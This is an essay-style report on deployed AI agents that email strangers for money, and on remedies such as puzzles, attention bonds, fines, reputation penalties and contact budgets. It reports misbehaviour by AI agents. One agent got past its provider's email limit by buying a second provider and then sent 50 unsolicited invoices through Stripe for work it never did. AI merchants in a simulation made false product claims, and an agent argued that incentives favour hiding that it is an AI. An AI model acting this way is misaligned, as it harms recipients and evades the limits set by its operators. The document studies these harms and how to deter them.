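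Malhotra (2026), in *Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem*, does treat trust as a shared stock and attention as each person's limited budget, although the simulated people follow simple rules instead of using language models. Let *T* be trust, from 0 to 1, *g* the share of attention that goes to credible content and *m* the share that goes to misinformation:

change in *T* = *αg*(1 − *T*) − *βmT*.

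Here *α* is the strength of repair and *β* the strength of harm. If attention stayed fixed, trust would settle at *αg*/(*αg* + *βm*). With 70% of attention on credible content, trust would settle at 70% if repair and harm were equally strong, but at about 37% if harm were four times as strong.

In the model, credible content takes more effort to process when trust is low, so people pay less attention to it, which slows repair and lowers trust further. Whether trust recovered or collapsed depended mainly on how strong repair was relative to harm. Malhotra chose both strengths instead of estimating them from data, so the model can't predict how much misinformation a real channel can survive. Email could get stuck in a similar way, because honest senders can't rebuild trust with people who delete every stranger's message unread.

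## Reports of deployed agents that email strangers for money

The closest real-world match to these simulations is iLands, a platform whose agents sent Jeff Sebo about 40 emails in a week. Its users create agents, and iLands provides what the agents need to work online, including email. Each agent's business metric is a balance that falls with every action, because actions use tokens that somebody has to pay for. The agents therefore look for paid jobs. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) argues that they are earning their own upkeep, not money for their creators, though Koebler notes that the creators could in theory profit too.

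### What the agents sent, and to whom

An agent called Leo Ashford told Ernie Smith, the freelance writer behind Tedium, that a page on his website repeated a myth. The correction was a sales pitch, since Ashford and other iLands agents were offering to do Smith's research, the kind of work he does for a living, for about $25. Other agents offered to check an article's facts for $20 or to describe footage from exposed surveillance cameras. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, reports that an agent called Valdris asked Rascal, a site about tabletop games, to announce the agent's five-page adventure.

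Some emails appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that its shrinking token budget made looking for work "a survival mechanic". It also mentioned an outlet it had not contacted because the outlet had a policy against AI-written submissions, so publishing that policy seems to have prevented at least one email.

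The recipients' counts cover different periods:

| Recipient | Emails from iLands agents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff Sebo | about 40 | about a week from September 9 |
| Ernie Smith | more than a dozen | three days |
| Futurism's staff | more than a dozen | six weeks |
| 404 Media's staff | 3 | a few hours |

Sebo first wrote on X that he had received at least 30. Smith's article also reports half a dozen in two days, and in a post on the same day Smith (2026) counted four in three hours. Smith's figures could all be true, but they can't support an estimate of the total. The emails were spread very unevenly among recipients. Sebo alone received about three times as many in a week as Futurism's newsroom reported for six weeks (about a dozen). His research on AI consciousness may make him an obvious person for an AI agent to email.

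Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo on X. The company's own review found that nobody had directed the emails, but a platform can encourage unwanted email without telling any agent to send it. Agents that need money and can write to anyone have a reason to approach strangers.

Tang said that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still reviewing rate limits, controls for stopping contact, and deduplication across agents. Deduplication would presumably keep several agents from contacting the same person. Koebler confirmed that the new link lets people unsubscribe from all iLands emails at once. With that option, Sebo could have stopped the emails after the first one, whereas opting out of a single agent would not have stopped emails from others.

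iLands agents were still looking for work in October. favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, is a post by one of them on dev.to, a site for programmers. The agent compared Smith's counts, concluded that the emails were real but their scale was unclear, and invited readers to send it claims to check. It distinguished itself from agents that had "emailed strangers who never asked". Posting in public is less intrusive than email, because readers choose what to open, although enough posts of this kind would crowd out others on the site. It isn't clear whether iLands has introduced the limits it was reviewing.

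### Why a limit on each agent would not have helped

Individually, most of these emails were a minor nuisance. The agents usually admitted to being AI, asked for small sums, and wrote about something connected with the recipient. No report describes a single iLands agent sending one person a large number of emails. The burden came from many agents choosing the same person, which makes this the clearest real case of the congestion problem.

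A cap on each agent's emails would have changed very little. In August iLands boasted that more than 700 of its agents had accounts on X, according to Tangermann. If each of 700 agents could email a given person only once a month, that person could still receive 700 emails a month, or about 23 a day. Fewer than 6% of those agents could have sent Sebo his 40 emails by writing once each. To prevent this, somebody has to count the emails each recipient gets from all the agents together.

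iLands was in a position to do that, because its agents shared a platform and a domain. Every email Smith received came from iLands.app. Mailbox providers can therefore hold all the agents responsible for complaints about any of them, as in the earlier example of ten agents on one domain, and this gives the company a commercial reason to restrain them. Recipients can also block the whole domain.

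Agents are harder to control when people run them separately. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from Kudzu, an agent running on somebody's laptop. Kudzu wrote that its creator had spent $147.17 on computing and that it had earned nothing. If 700 people each ran an agent like Kudzu from their own address, a popular recipient could have the same problem as Sebo, but no company would see all the emails or be able to offer a single way to opt out.

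The iLands agents' openness about being AIs also made their emails easy to recognise, but it may not last. The security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the agent's complaint that websites blocked it in the same way whether or not it declared itself an AI. "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment," the agent wrote. Recipients create the same incentive if they delete every message from a declared AI unread, because agents that hide what they are will then get more replies.

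### An agent with an app to sell

Researchers who run an agent can see what led it to send an email, not just the email its recipients see. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour test in July 2026 in which Saul, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul had $350, a computer, an email account and unlimited use of the model.

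In the company's summary, Saul was instructed to grow the business as much as possible. Chu (2026), in *GPT-5.6当老板*, a Chinese-language InfoQ article, gives a harsher version, in which Saul was told that this was the firm's last review and that the firm would close permanently unless revenue and users grew significantly. Unspent money would be worthless, and results after the deadline wouldn't count.

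Saul made some useful changes to the app, then spent most of the day looking for a way to promote it. Technical barriers kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors interfered with its attempts to advertise through Apple and Meta. It then repeatedly emailed people who had joined TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unreleased versions of apps. Bottleneck Labs calls this spam but doesn't say how many messages Saul sent.

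Saul made one much better-judged approach, asking Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a patient support group, whether it could promote the app on the group's site. Roberts agreed within a few hours. When a bot check stopped Saul from posting, it asked Roberts to post on its behalf, and he agreed. A single relevant request reached an audience that Saul couldn't reach on its own, but also left Roberts with part of the work.

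Saul then paid $99.50 to recruit 50 testers and raise the number of users. It set up the campaign to reward testers for buying the app, but the 24 hours ended before the testers could start. In the last 12 hours Saul also changed the price six times and finally made the app free in the hope of more downloads. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' headline gives the loss as $447, but Saul's balance fell only from $350 to $250.50. That $99.50 equals the cost of the testers. The other $347.50 or so was probably the cost of running the model, which didn't come out of Saul's account. The company's next report counts such costs as losses.

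Some online commenters Chu quoted blamed the instruction, because it demanded immediate growth and gave Saul no reason to protect the firm's reputation after the deadline. Others replied that Saul could have said the goal was out of reach. They also pointed out that the researchers hadn't limited its emails or required anyone to approve them. Most firms wouldn't write such an extreme instruction, but an end-of-quarter sales target can create a milder version of the same pressure.

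### When the email limit runs out

The follow-up gave seven agents, each using a different model, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2,797 emails in total and earned nothing from customers.

An agent using xAI's Grok 4.5 started a service that rewrote CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where job seekers had posted them for employers. Some recipients told the agent to stop, and one complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Unlike in the iLands case, a limit on each sender would have helped, because one agent was emailing the same person repeatedly. The damage could also outlast the emails if job seekers stop posting their addresses.

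Another agent, using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, offered to check the quality of publicly available software. It produced free reports on people's projects and emailed the owners. When it reached its email provider's limit, it paid for a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that provider blocked it. The agent then sent 50 invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself. They ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. None of the recipients had ordered the work, and the agent hadn't done it.

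The agent's written reasoning shows that it chose invoices because Stripe's emails were likely to arrive and didn't count towards its own email limit. It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive but decided it was a legitimate way to follow up a free report. The email limits didn't lead it to reconsider whether people wanted its messages. Its invoices used people's trust in a payment company, and an unexpected bill takes more time and worry to deal with than an advertisement. The Grok agent did the same on a smaller scale, with invoices for $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice after it found out.

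Some agents behaved differently. Saul, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, sent 20 messages offering to improve people's web pages, got no replies and then tried to buy publicity. Almost all the agents were idle most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight.

None of these reports describes an agent posting a fake review, so the best field evidence on fake reviews still comes from human sellers. The nearest example is a recommendation on X that a software developer gave the Qwen agent in exchange for a free report. The developer wrote that he had used the service on his own project and found it useful. His post doesn't mention the exchange, and readers might have trusted it less if it had, but it isn't a fake review in the FTC's sense if he really used the service. Saul's plan to reward testers for buying the app resembles how Amazon sellers recruit reviewers on Facebook, but Bottleneck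 Labs doesn't say that Saul asked for reviews.

### How far to trust these cases

These cases show that agents with a financial goal do send unwanted email to real people. Bottleneck Labs' records show one way this can happen. An agent tries ordinary marketing, runs into barriers and uses whatever channel remains open. The records don't show how common this is. At least three of the seven agents in the follow-up sent unsolicited messages, but each model was run only once, so another attempt might have gone differently.

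The iLands reports can't be used to calculate a rate either, because none gives the total number of emails or agents. Most of the reports come from journalists and people who study AI, who are likely targets because of their interests and often have public addresses. Agents could also be emailing dentists or plumbers without anyone publishing a count.

Even the claims of failure warrant some caution. Kudzu and Yun reported their lack of earnings in emails that sought attention or money, and a story of hardship may help with both. Koebler received a similar pitch about how AI agents were selling and almost nobody was buying. An agent with a steady income from cold email would have little reason to tell a journalist, so successful agents are probably missing from these reports. Bottleneck Labs' figures are more reliable because they come from the agents' accounts.

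### Whether unprofitable spam would stop by itself

People who want only profit may stop paying for these tactics if they earn nothing. In the follow-up test, running the models cost about $2,800 and other expenses came to $360, for a total of about $3,160. If recipients spent five seconds on each of the 2,797 emails, they lost just under four hours in total, worth about $97 at the wage that Rao and Reiley used. The sender lost more than 30 times as much as the recipients did, whereas recipients and their email providers bear nearly all the losses from criminal spam.

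This depends heavily on the cost of an email. The agents spent about $1.13 for each one they sent, although much of that paid for other work, such as building websites. At $1.13 per email, an agent that charges $25 for a job, like those that wrote to Smith, would need one sale for every 22 emails to break even. An agent built only for sending email might spend one cent on each, and would then need one sale for every 2,500.

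Getting no sales from 2,797 emails doesn't rule out a true rate as high as one sale in 930. At that rate, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of no sales, assuming each email had the same chance. At $25 a job, it would bring in 2.7 cents per email. That is far too little to cover what the agents in the test spent, but an agent that spent one cent per email would make a profit of 1.7 cents on each.

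The agents' lack of revenue may also have more to do with what they were selling. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' own real-money test, which began on November 30 and in which three newer models each started five businesses. All 15 lost money and together they made only 12 sales, although the rules banned cold outreach. Agents that can't yet sell much by other means are unlikely to sell much by email. If they get better at offering things people want, each email will be worth more to the sender, and cold email could become profitable even if it costs the same to send. Some of it would then also be useful to recipients.

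Spam can also continue when every sender soon quits, as long as new ones replace them. The agents in the follow-up test sent an average of 400 emails each. If 1,000 people a month tried a similar agent and gave up when it failed, they would send 400,000 emails a month without making a profit. Some would start out of curiosity or because a platform had promised them income. Each would have to learn separately that the tactic doesn't make money, and would bother the people they emailed in the process.

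Operators who want a profit may replace a failed tactic with a worse one. The Qwen agent's invoices averaged $247, and the seven agents cost an average of about $451 each to run, so two average payments would have covered one agent's costs. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, so we can't tell from its zero revenue whether anyone would have paid. A less attentive operator, or one who didn't mind the invoices, would have left them in people's inboxes.

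## Measures that make senders and sellers bear the cost

People will keep trying out agents that email strangers as long as a failed attempt costs them little. An ideal measure would charge whoever causes the harm, in proportion to it, without burdening honest people who email strangers. Few proposals come close to this, and even fewer have evidence from real use.

### Puzzles as postage

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed making the sender's computer do extra work for each email. The recipient's software would accept a stranger's message only if the sender's computer had solved a puzzle. In the simplest version, software turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number. The sender's computer must find a second number whose square, when divided by a large prime, leaves the first number as the remainder. For a 1,024-bit prime,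 known methods need at least about a thousand multiplications to find the answer, but checking it takes only one.

The sender must solve a separate computational puzzle for each message to each recipient. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a person who writes 20 emails a day would use just over three minutes of computer time. A spammer with one machine would need 116 days to send a million. Recipients could exempt their regular correspondents. A legitimate bulk sender could pay a fee to an authority that knew a shortcut to the solutions, and the authority could pass the fee on to recipients.

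Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to limit spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost up to $1 a day, including its purchase price, and that the spammer would want another $1 in profit. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per message, 2,000 messages a day would bring in that $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds. If spammers instead hijacked a million computers, the puzzles would have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day to keep spam to 1% of legitimate email.

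These limits look generous for the average computer, which sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. But some honest people send far more than average, and spammers who buy machines can choose fast ones. Laurie and Clayton checked the limits against records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
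|---|---|---|
| Limit per computer per day | 2,000 emails | 250 emails |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average honest sender | 8 times, allowing for faster machines | 4 times |
| Honest customers above that margin | 0.62% | 1.56% |

Many people switch on a computer shortly before they send email, so the hourly figures are worse, and the puzzles would delay between 5% and 13% of customers. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable, according to CircleID, a site about internet policy. In the mailing-list exchange *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that requiring puzzles only for first contact might change the result, though it would add complications.

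Puzzles would do even less to stop agents that already spend heavily on thinking. By Laurie and Clayton's figures, 346 seconds of computing costs about 0.4 cents, while the agents in Bottleneck Labs' follow-up test spent about $1.13 per email. The added cost would be significant for an agent built only for sending, at one cent per email, but many such agents would still find it worth paying.

Charging money would remove the advantage that fast computers have over slow ones, but honest senders would pay most of the charges. In the slides for their talk, Laurie and Clayton estimate that a one-cent charge would cost $91 billion a year.

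### Deposits that recipients can keep

An attention bond charges senders for unwanted messages but not for welcome ones. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes a scheme in which each recipient sets a price for messages from strangers. A stranger deposits that amount to have a message delivered, and after reading it the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it. People the recipient already knows pay nothing.

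In the BU Today interview *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne suggested charging a few cents per unwanted message. If the bond is five cents and recipients keep it 80% of the time, the average email costs its sender four cents. The table compares this cost with the sender's gain, valuing a sales reply at $50 as in the earlier example.

| Sender | Emails sent | Bonds lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
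| Sales firm with Belkins's reply rate | 222 | $8.88 | $50 |
| Sales firm with a hundredth of that reply rate | 22,200 | $888 | $50 |
| Agent that sells one $25 job per 1,000 emails | 1,000 | $40 | $25 |

Only the first of these senders would keep sending. A student who writes to ten researchers would lose five cents if nine of them were glad to get the message. The bond also covers the cost of a message to a worker on an average wage, which Rao and Reiley estimated at 3.5 cents. A manager who earns $100 an hour and spends ten seconds on each message loses about 28 cents, so she might ask for a 30-cent bond. The careful sales firm would then lose $53 per reply and stop writing to people like her.

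Loder and colleagues show that recipients have a reason to set the bond too high. Let *S* be the most a sender can gain from a message after paying to send it, and *L* the recipient's average loss from reading one. If senders' gains range evenly from zero to *S* and the recipient always keeps the bond *b*, a share (*S* − *b*)/*S* of messages still arrives, and the recipient makes *b* − *L* on each. The recipient therefore does best by charging

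*b* = (*S* + *L*)/2.

The best bond for senders and recipients together is *L*, because then nobody sends a message that gains the sender less than it costs the reader. With *S* at 20 cents and *L* at 3.5, a recipient would charge 11.75 cents and receive 41% of the messages, while a bond of 3.5 cents would let through 83%.

Bonds can do better than a filter that makes no mistakes. Such a filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not read, including one that would take two cents' worth of the recipient's time and earn the sender $10. With a bond, the sender can pay the recipient for that time, and both gain.

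A recipient could keep a sender's bond even when the message was welcome. Loder and colleagues expect many recipients to return it, because a refund shows interest and a reputation for fairness attracts useful senders. They concede that some might pretend to be interested in a subject to collect bonds.

Some experimental evidence supports charging senders. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment with email stamps in which people who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. However, recipients didn't treat a stamp as a sign that the message was valuable.

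*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested refundable deposits in simulated societies of 1,000 to 16,000 AI agents. One agent looked for ten partners among 24 suitable ones, and the researchers added enough spam to ensure that agents reading messages in order of arrival never reached its request. When agents read messages with deposits first, and the sender knew whom to contact, the request reached about 60% of suitable partners at every society size.

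In that test, spammers never paid the deposit. When attackers matched it, the deposit's advantage disappeared, and when they paid double, no genuine request got read. A fixed deposit therefore works only if it is more than attackers are willing to lose. Deposits were also less effective when only some agents used them. On a contact network from a real organisation, deposits used by half the agents gave 42% of the full benefit if senders wrote to recipients directly, but only 5% if agents had to forward requests.

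No large email provider has adopted attention bonds, and John Levine gave several good reasons in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice*. Fraudsters could issue worthless bonds or trick people into sending messages and keep their deposits. PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that bonds on one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many payments. A deposit of $2, trivial for an American, could be a large part of a week's spending money for a student in Iraq, who might also lack a bank account. The system would also need a reliable way to identify senders, and with one, providers could judge senders by reputation without moving any money.

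Lim (2008) argued in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers are a problem for attention bonds too. According to Nakamoto, a cryptocurrency site, large providers' filters improved enough to make paid schemes seem unnecessary.

AI agents weaken one of Levine's objections, because software can handle payments that people would find tedious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets agents make purchases and merchants see that an agent is paying. Fraud would remain a problem, and an agent short of money might invite deposits from strangers to earn more.

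The effect of a charge also depends on who receives it. In 2006 Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk senders for direct access to inboxes. Van Alstyne told BU Today that this would probably reduce fraudulent email but increase unsolicited advertising. A provider that earns money from each delivery has a reason to let in more advertising, while its users still lose time dealing with it.

### Fines for spam and fake reviews

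Fines can shift the cost to senders without a new payment system, but only if an authority can find the sender and has time to pursue the case. Under America's CAN-SPAM Act, a firm also pays nothing for its first lawful message to each person, so if 700 firms each email the same person once, that person has to opt out 700 times.

Under the European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, as under the British rules, a firm generally needs an individual's consent before sending them marketing email, with an exception for existing customers. Each member state decides how to protect companies from unsolicited marketing. Requiring consent makes even the first unwanted email unlawful, but it also prevents some offers that recipients would have welcomed.

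Neither approach stops criminals who ignore it. Loder and colleagues note that spammers hide behind hijacked computers and send mail across borders, and they describe the early results of CAN-SPAM as poor. The law works better against firms with a known address. In 2024 the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million, then the FTC's largest CAN-SPAM penalty, over alleged violations that included failing to honour opt-out requests.

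The penalties for fake reviews are large enough to deter sellers who expect enforcement. If a fake review earns a seller $50 in extra profit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the FTC's maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation would cancel the gain. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. A warning costs a firm nothing by itself, but it makes it harder for the firm to claim ignorance later.

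A British law that took effect in April 2025 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them, whereas the American rule mainly targets the businesses that create or buy them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake reviews, and the threat of a fine gives them a stronger reason to act.

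The CMA had been investigating Google and Amazon since 2021 under older law. In January 2025 Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that used fake reviews, and to delete the reviews of repeat offenders for at least six months. In June Amazon agreed to penalise sellers who inflate their ratings, including by banning them. Losing a rating or an account takes away what the seller was trying to gain. But the investigations took about four years, while many campaigns to recruit fake reviewers end within a week. These promises don't show whether fake reviews became less common.

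Using an agent doesn't remove a firm's responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its website chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a fare rather than spam or reviews, but the reasoning probably extends to a sales agent.

Penalties are less certain when an agent breaks the law without being told to. To fine a firm under its review rule, the FTC has to show that the firm knew the conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances implied it knew. A firm could say it didn't know its agent was inventing customers, but that would be less convincing if it had ignored complaints or the agent's logs. Responsibility is also less clear on a platform like iLands, where a user creates the agent and the company supplies its email address. Under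 CAN-SPAM, more than one party can be responsible for sending the same message.

### A reputation penalty for agents that lie

A marketplace can penalise sellers much faster than a court can, but it often can't tell which product claims are true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty that relies only on complaints.

Researchers built simulated markets from real catalogues covering 3,350 brands. Thirty AI merchants wrote competing product listings, and the researchers checked any attributes the merchants added against the full catalogue record. In a preliminary test, the researchers told the models to be honest but also pressured them to beat rivals, and 63–80% of the attributes the models added were false.

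The marketplace sees a complaint rate *D*, which includes mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers. Each seller has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, and loses

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

each round, then regains part of the distance to a perfect score. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold *τ* forgives the complaints that even an honest seller would get, and *λ* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with better reputations. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers question trusted sellers less, so each complaint about one probably stands for more deception.

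With *τ* set to 0.075 and *λ* to 3.6, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At a 20% complaint rate, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.575*c*, while one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.35*c*. The marketplace can estimate *τ* from the complaint rates of its best sellers, as long as most sellers are nearly honest. It can't estimate *λ* from complaints alone, because it doesn't know which deceived buyers stayed silent, so it has to make an assumption about how buyers behave. It doesn't have to check individual products.

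Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% when the researchers removed the threshold and 96% under three standard reputation rules. Sellers with falling reputations also reached fewer buyers, which limited the harm from their false claims.

The penalty alone barely made the merchants more honest. Their behaviour changed when each fall in reputation also triggered a note that their last change to the listing was hurting them, with an instruction to reverse it. When the note stayed in place after the reputation recovered, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that made them most often, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the lasting note, merchants started making false claims again once their scores improved.

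Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect, so prompting merchants to reflect wasn't enough. But the neutral note didn't tell merchants to undo anything, so obedience remains a possible explanation. A marketplace could send sellers a similar notice, but it couldn't make their private agents act on it.

A perfectly calculating seller could also exploit the forgiven complaints by lying just enough to stay under the threshold, which would mislead about 2.3% of buyers. Models told to try this lied too much and lost their reputations. The method stops working when deceived buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. The researchers didn't test colluding merchants or live markets. A real seller with a ruined reputation might also open a new account.

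### Limits on many agents at once

Penalties for deception don't prevent congestion from honest messages, and the congestion model showed that one sender's restraint doesn't either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, concludes that a system's shared rules have to enforce restraint, because competitors will take whatever a careful agent leaves. This conclusion rests on theory and simulations rather than measurements of deployed agents, but it fits what happened on iLands.

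The framework recommends pricing, quotas or rationing for a shared resource, along with automatic slowdowns when total use gets too high. It advises keeping the trigger for those slowdowns secret so that agents can't stay just below it. For email, a quota could be a contact budget, which limits how many messages one person receives from a whole group of agents. With a budget of two a week, Jeff Sebo would have received two emails from iLands agents instead of about 40.

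Under a budget, the platform still needs a way to pick the most useful messages. If it picked two of the 40 at random, the best one would have a 5% chance of getting through. If it took the first two, agents would have a reason to write early, before checking whether the recipient was likely to be interested. The platform could rank the messages by relevance or ask agents for deposits, but then whose messages got through would depend on the ranking or the price.

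A platform could deduplicate messages by cancelling one that repeats another agent's approach, or by combining several requests into one. This would help when copies of a model pick the same target, and it would also catch cruder abuse. The framework cites 60 duplicate posts by one actor on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, that tried to manipulate the agents reading them. Sharing records between companies is harder because a list of who has contacted whom reveals customers and private interests.

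iLands can impose such limits on its own platform, but separate firms would need a common agreement and someone to enforce it. For agents that people run themselves, only the recipient's mailbox provider may be able to count the messages, and it sees only those sent by email.

Limits also fail if one agent can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Verified identity would tie each agent to a person or firm, so penalties could follow that person or firm to a new account or domain. The framework describes identity and reputation systems for agents on the open internet as largely immature, and operators can choose not to take part. Perfect verification would stop one person from claiming 700 quotas, but it wouldn't solve congestion, because 700 real people can each run one agent. The contact budget would limit what all of those agents could send.

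### Who pays when the rules tighten

Almost every measure places some burden on honest newcomers. CircleID cites research finding that a computer sending email for the first time is more than 95% likely to be sending spam. A mailbox provider that blocked all such computers would stop about 19 spammers for every honest sender it blocked. The provider may consider that a good trade, but the ratio doesn't help the honest senders who can't get their email through.

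Better filtering has also given a few companies a lot of power. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, trace how spam control moved from volunteer blocklists to private systems at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The volunteers sometimes blocked whole regions or providers unfairly, but they published reasonably clear criteria and had appeal procedures. The large providers don't tell senders why their software rejected a message, and the main industry forum on email abuse restricts its membership and doesn't publish its proceedings.

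Users now see less spam but have less say over the rules. Gamba and colleagues don't claim that reducing spam required giving users less say, and their history can't show whether an open system would have filtered spam equally well. They see a similar risk with AI agents, because platform companies dominate the board that oversees a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software, and user groups have no formal place on it. If a few companies also controlled agents' identities, a rejected sender might have nowhere to appeal. Publishing the criteria, explaining each refusal and allowing an independent appeal would reduce that risk, but would also help spammers learn how to get through.

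Stricter rules on one channel can push abuse into another. Loder and colleagues warn that a tax on email would move some messages to untaxed channels. Gamba and colleagues report that as filters improved, the attackers with the most resources turned from bulk spam to targeted phishing and business fraud, which are harder to detect. The Qwen agent similarly switched from emails to invoices, and a contact budget that counted only ordinary email would not have covered any of the 50 invoices.

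## What an agent should do about harms its reward ignores

A rule written for one channel doesn't cover what agents do on the next, so much depends on how an agent behaves when nothing stops it. Unwanted emails together make the channel worse, even though one more makes no noticeable difference. The recipient loses a few seconds, and email from strangers seems no less trustworthy than before. This is the usual excuse for sending one more, and every sender can use it.

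### Whether one more message matters

A sender might excuse two losses as too small to matter, the recipient's time and the recipient's trust. Five seconds of reading time is a small but real loss, and a sender who takes it from 5,000 people has taken nearly seven hours. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists ignoring very small effects as one of five mistakes in "moral mathematics". The loss of trust is harder to deal with, because no single message makes a recipient perceptibly more suspicious.

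Parfit's best-known example concerns effects of this second kind. A thousand torturers each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they put every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts wrongly. In his view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, if the person acting knows this and believes that enough others will act the same way.

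The condition about knowledge matters for email. A firm that sends sales pitches knows that thousands of other firms do too. The agents that wrote to Jeff Sebo may not have known about one another, so more of the blame belongs to whoever could see the pattern, such as the platform.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argued that a large harm cannot come from steps that each change nothing. If a victim feels fine at the start and terrible at the end, some step must have changed how the victim feels. Anyone who takes a step without knowing whether it is that one takes a small risk of causing a large harm. For example, if a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25, a shopper has one chance in 25 of triggering the next order. On average, each purchase causes one chicken's death.

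The same reasoning can estimate the harm from lost trust in dollars. Suppose a recipient stops reading strangers' emails after 200 worthless ones in a year, and so misses useful messages worth $40 to her. If the year's total is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 300, there is a 1 in 200 chance that it is exactly 200, in which case one fewer email would have kept her reading. Each email therefore does an expected 20 cents of damage, almost six times the value of the reading time it takes, which is 3.5 cents. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how lost trust could be the larger harm even though it looks smaller.

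In her reply to Kagan, *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky doubts that every case contains such a threshold. Pain may have no sharp boundaries, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, and the same may be true of suspicion. The expected-harm calculation can also fail when there is a threshold. If the recipient is certain to get at least 500 worthless emails anyway, one more does zero expected damage to her trust. The argument from expected harm therefore fails in the channels that are already most damaged.

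In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky suggests that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference by itself. It does so if the result is still uncertain and might not happen, partly because too few people act that way. On this view, an agent has a reason to hold back from sending emails as long as recipients might still keep reading them, even if no single email determines whether they do.

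### What if everyone did the same

Universalization, the idea behind one of the prompts in GovSim, avoids these calculations by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do something felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people reason this way. In one story, a man wants to use a new, more powerful fishing hook on a lake that can withstand a few such hooks but not many. Participants seem to have used universalization, because they found this less acceptable when many other people would also have liked to use the hook, even though nobody else was going to.

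This version suits email better than asking what would happen if everyone wrote. Few people want to ask a particular researcher about a footnote, so the student's question passes. Many more senders want to make a sales pitch. Suppose 1,000 firms buy the same list of 5,000 people. If each firm writes to the whole list, each person gets 1,000 emails and loses about 83 minutes. If each firm writes only to the 200 people it has the best reason to contact, the average person gets 40 emails and loses just over three minutes.

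But the answer depends on how the sender describes the act. The same email can be described as "telling a dentist about dental software", which sounds harmless, or as "writing to everyone whose address I can find", which doesn't. The test is also more useful for choosing a rule than for deciding what a sender should do after others have broken it. And people's judgments about a lake are evidence of how they think, but those judgments could still be wrong.

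In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Joseph Heath argues that society is justified in letting firms pursue profit because competition, under the right conditions, turns that pursuit into benefits for others. The conditions include prices that reflect the full cost of what firms do, and buyers who know what they are getting. A firm loses this justification when it profits from a market failure, by pushing costs onto outsiders or exploiting buyers' ignorance, so in his view it should refrain even where the law allows it. Spam pushes costs onto outsiders, and fake reviews exploit buyers' ignorance.

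Heath's view is demanding if taken literally, because every advertisement uses some attention that nobody pays for. Banning all such uses would stop a new supplier from ever introducing itself. A more workable version would require a firm to send only the messages it would still send if it had to pay for readers' time and any loss of trust.

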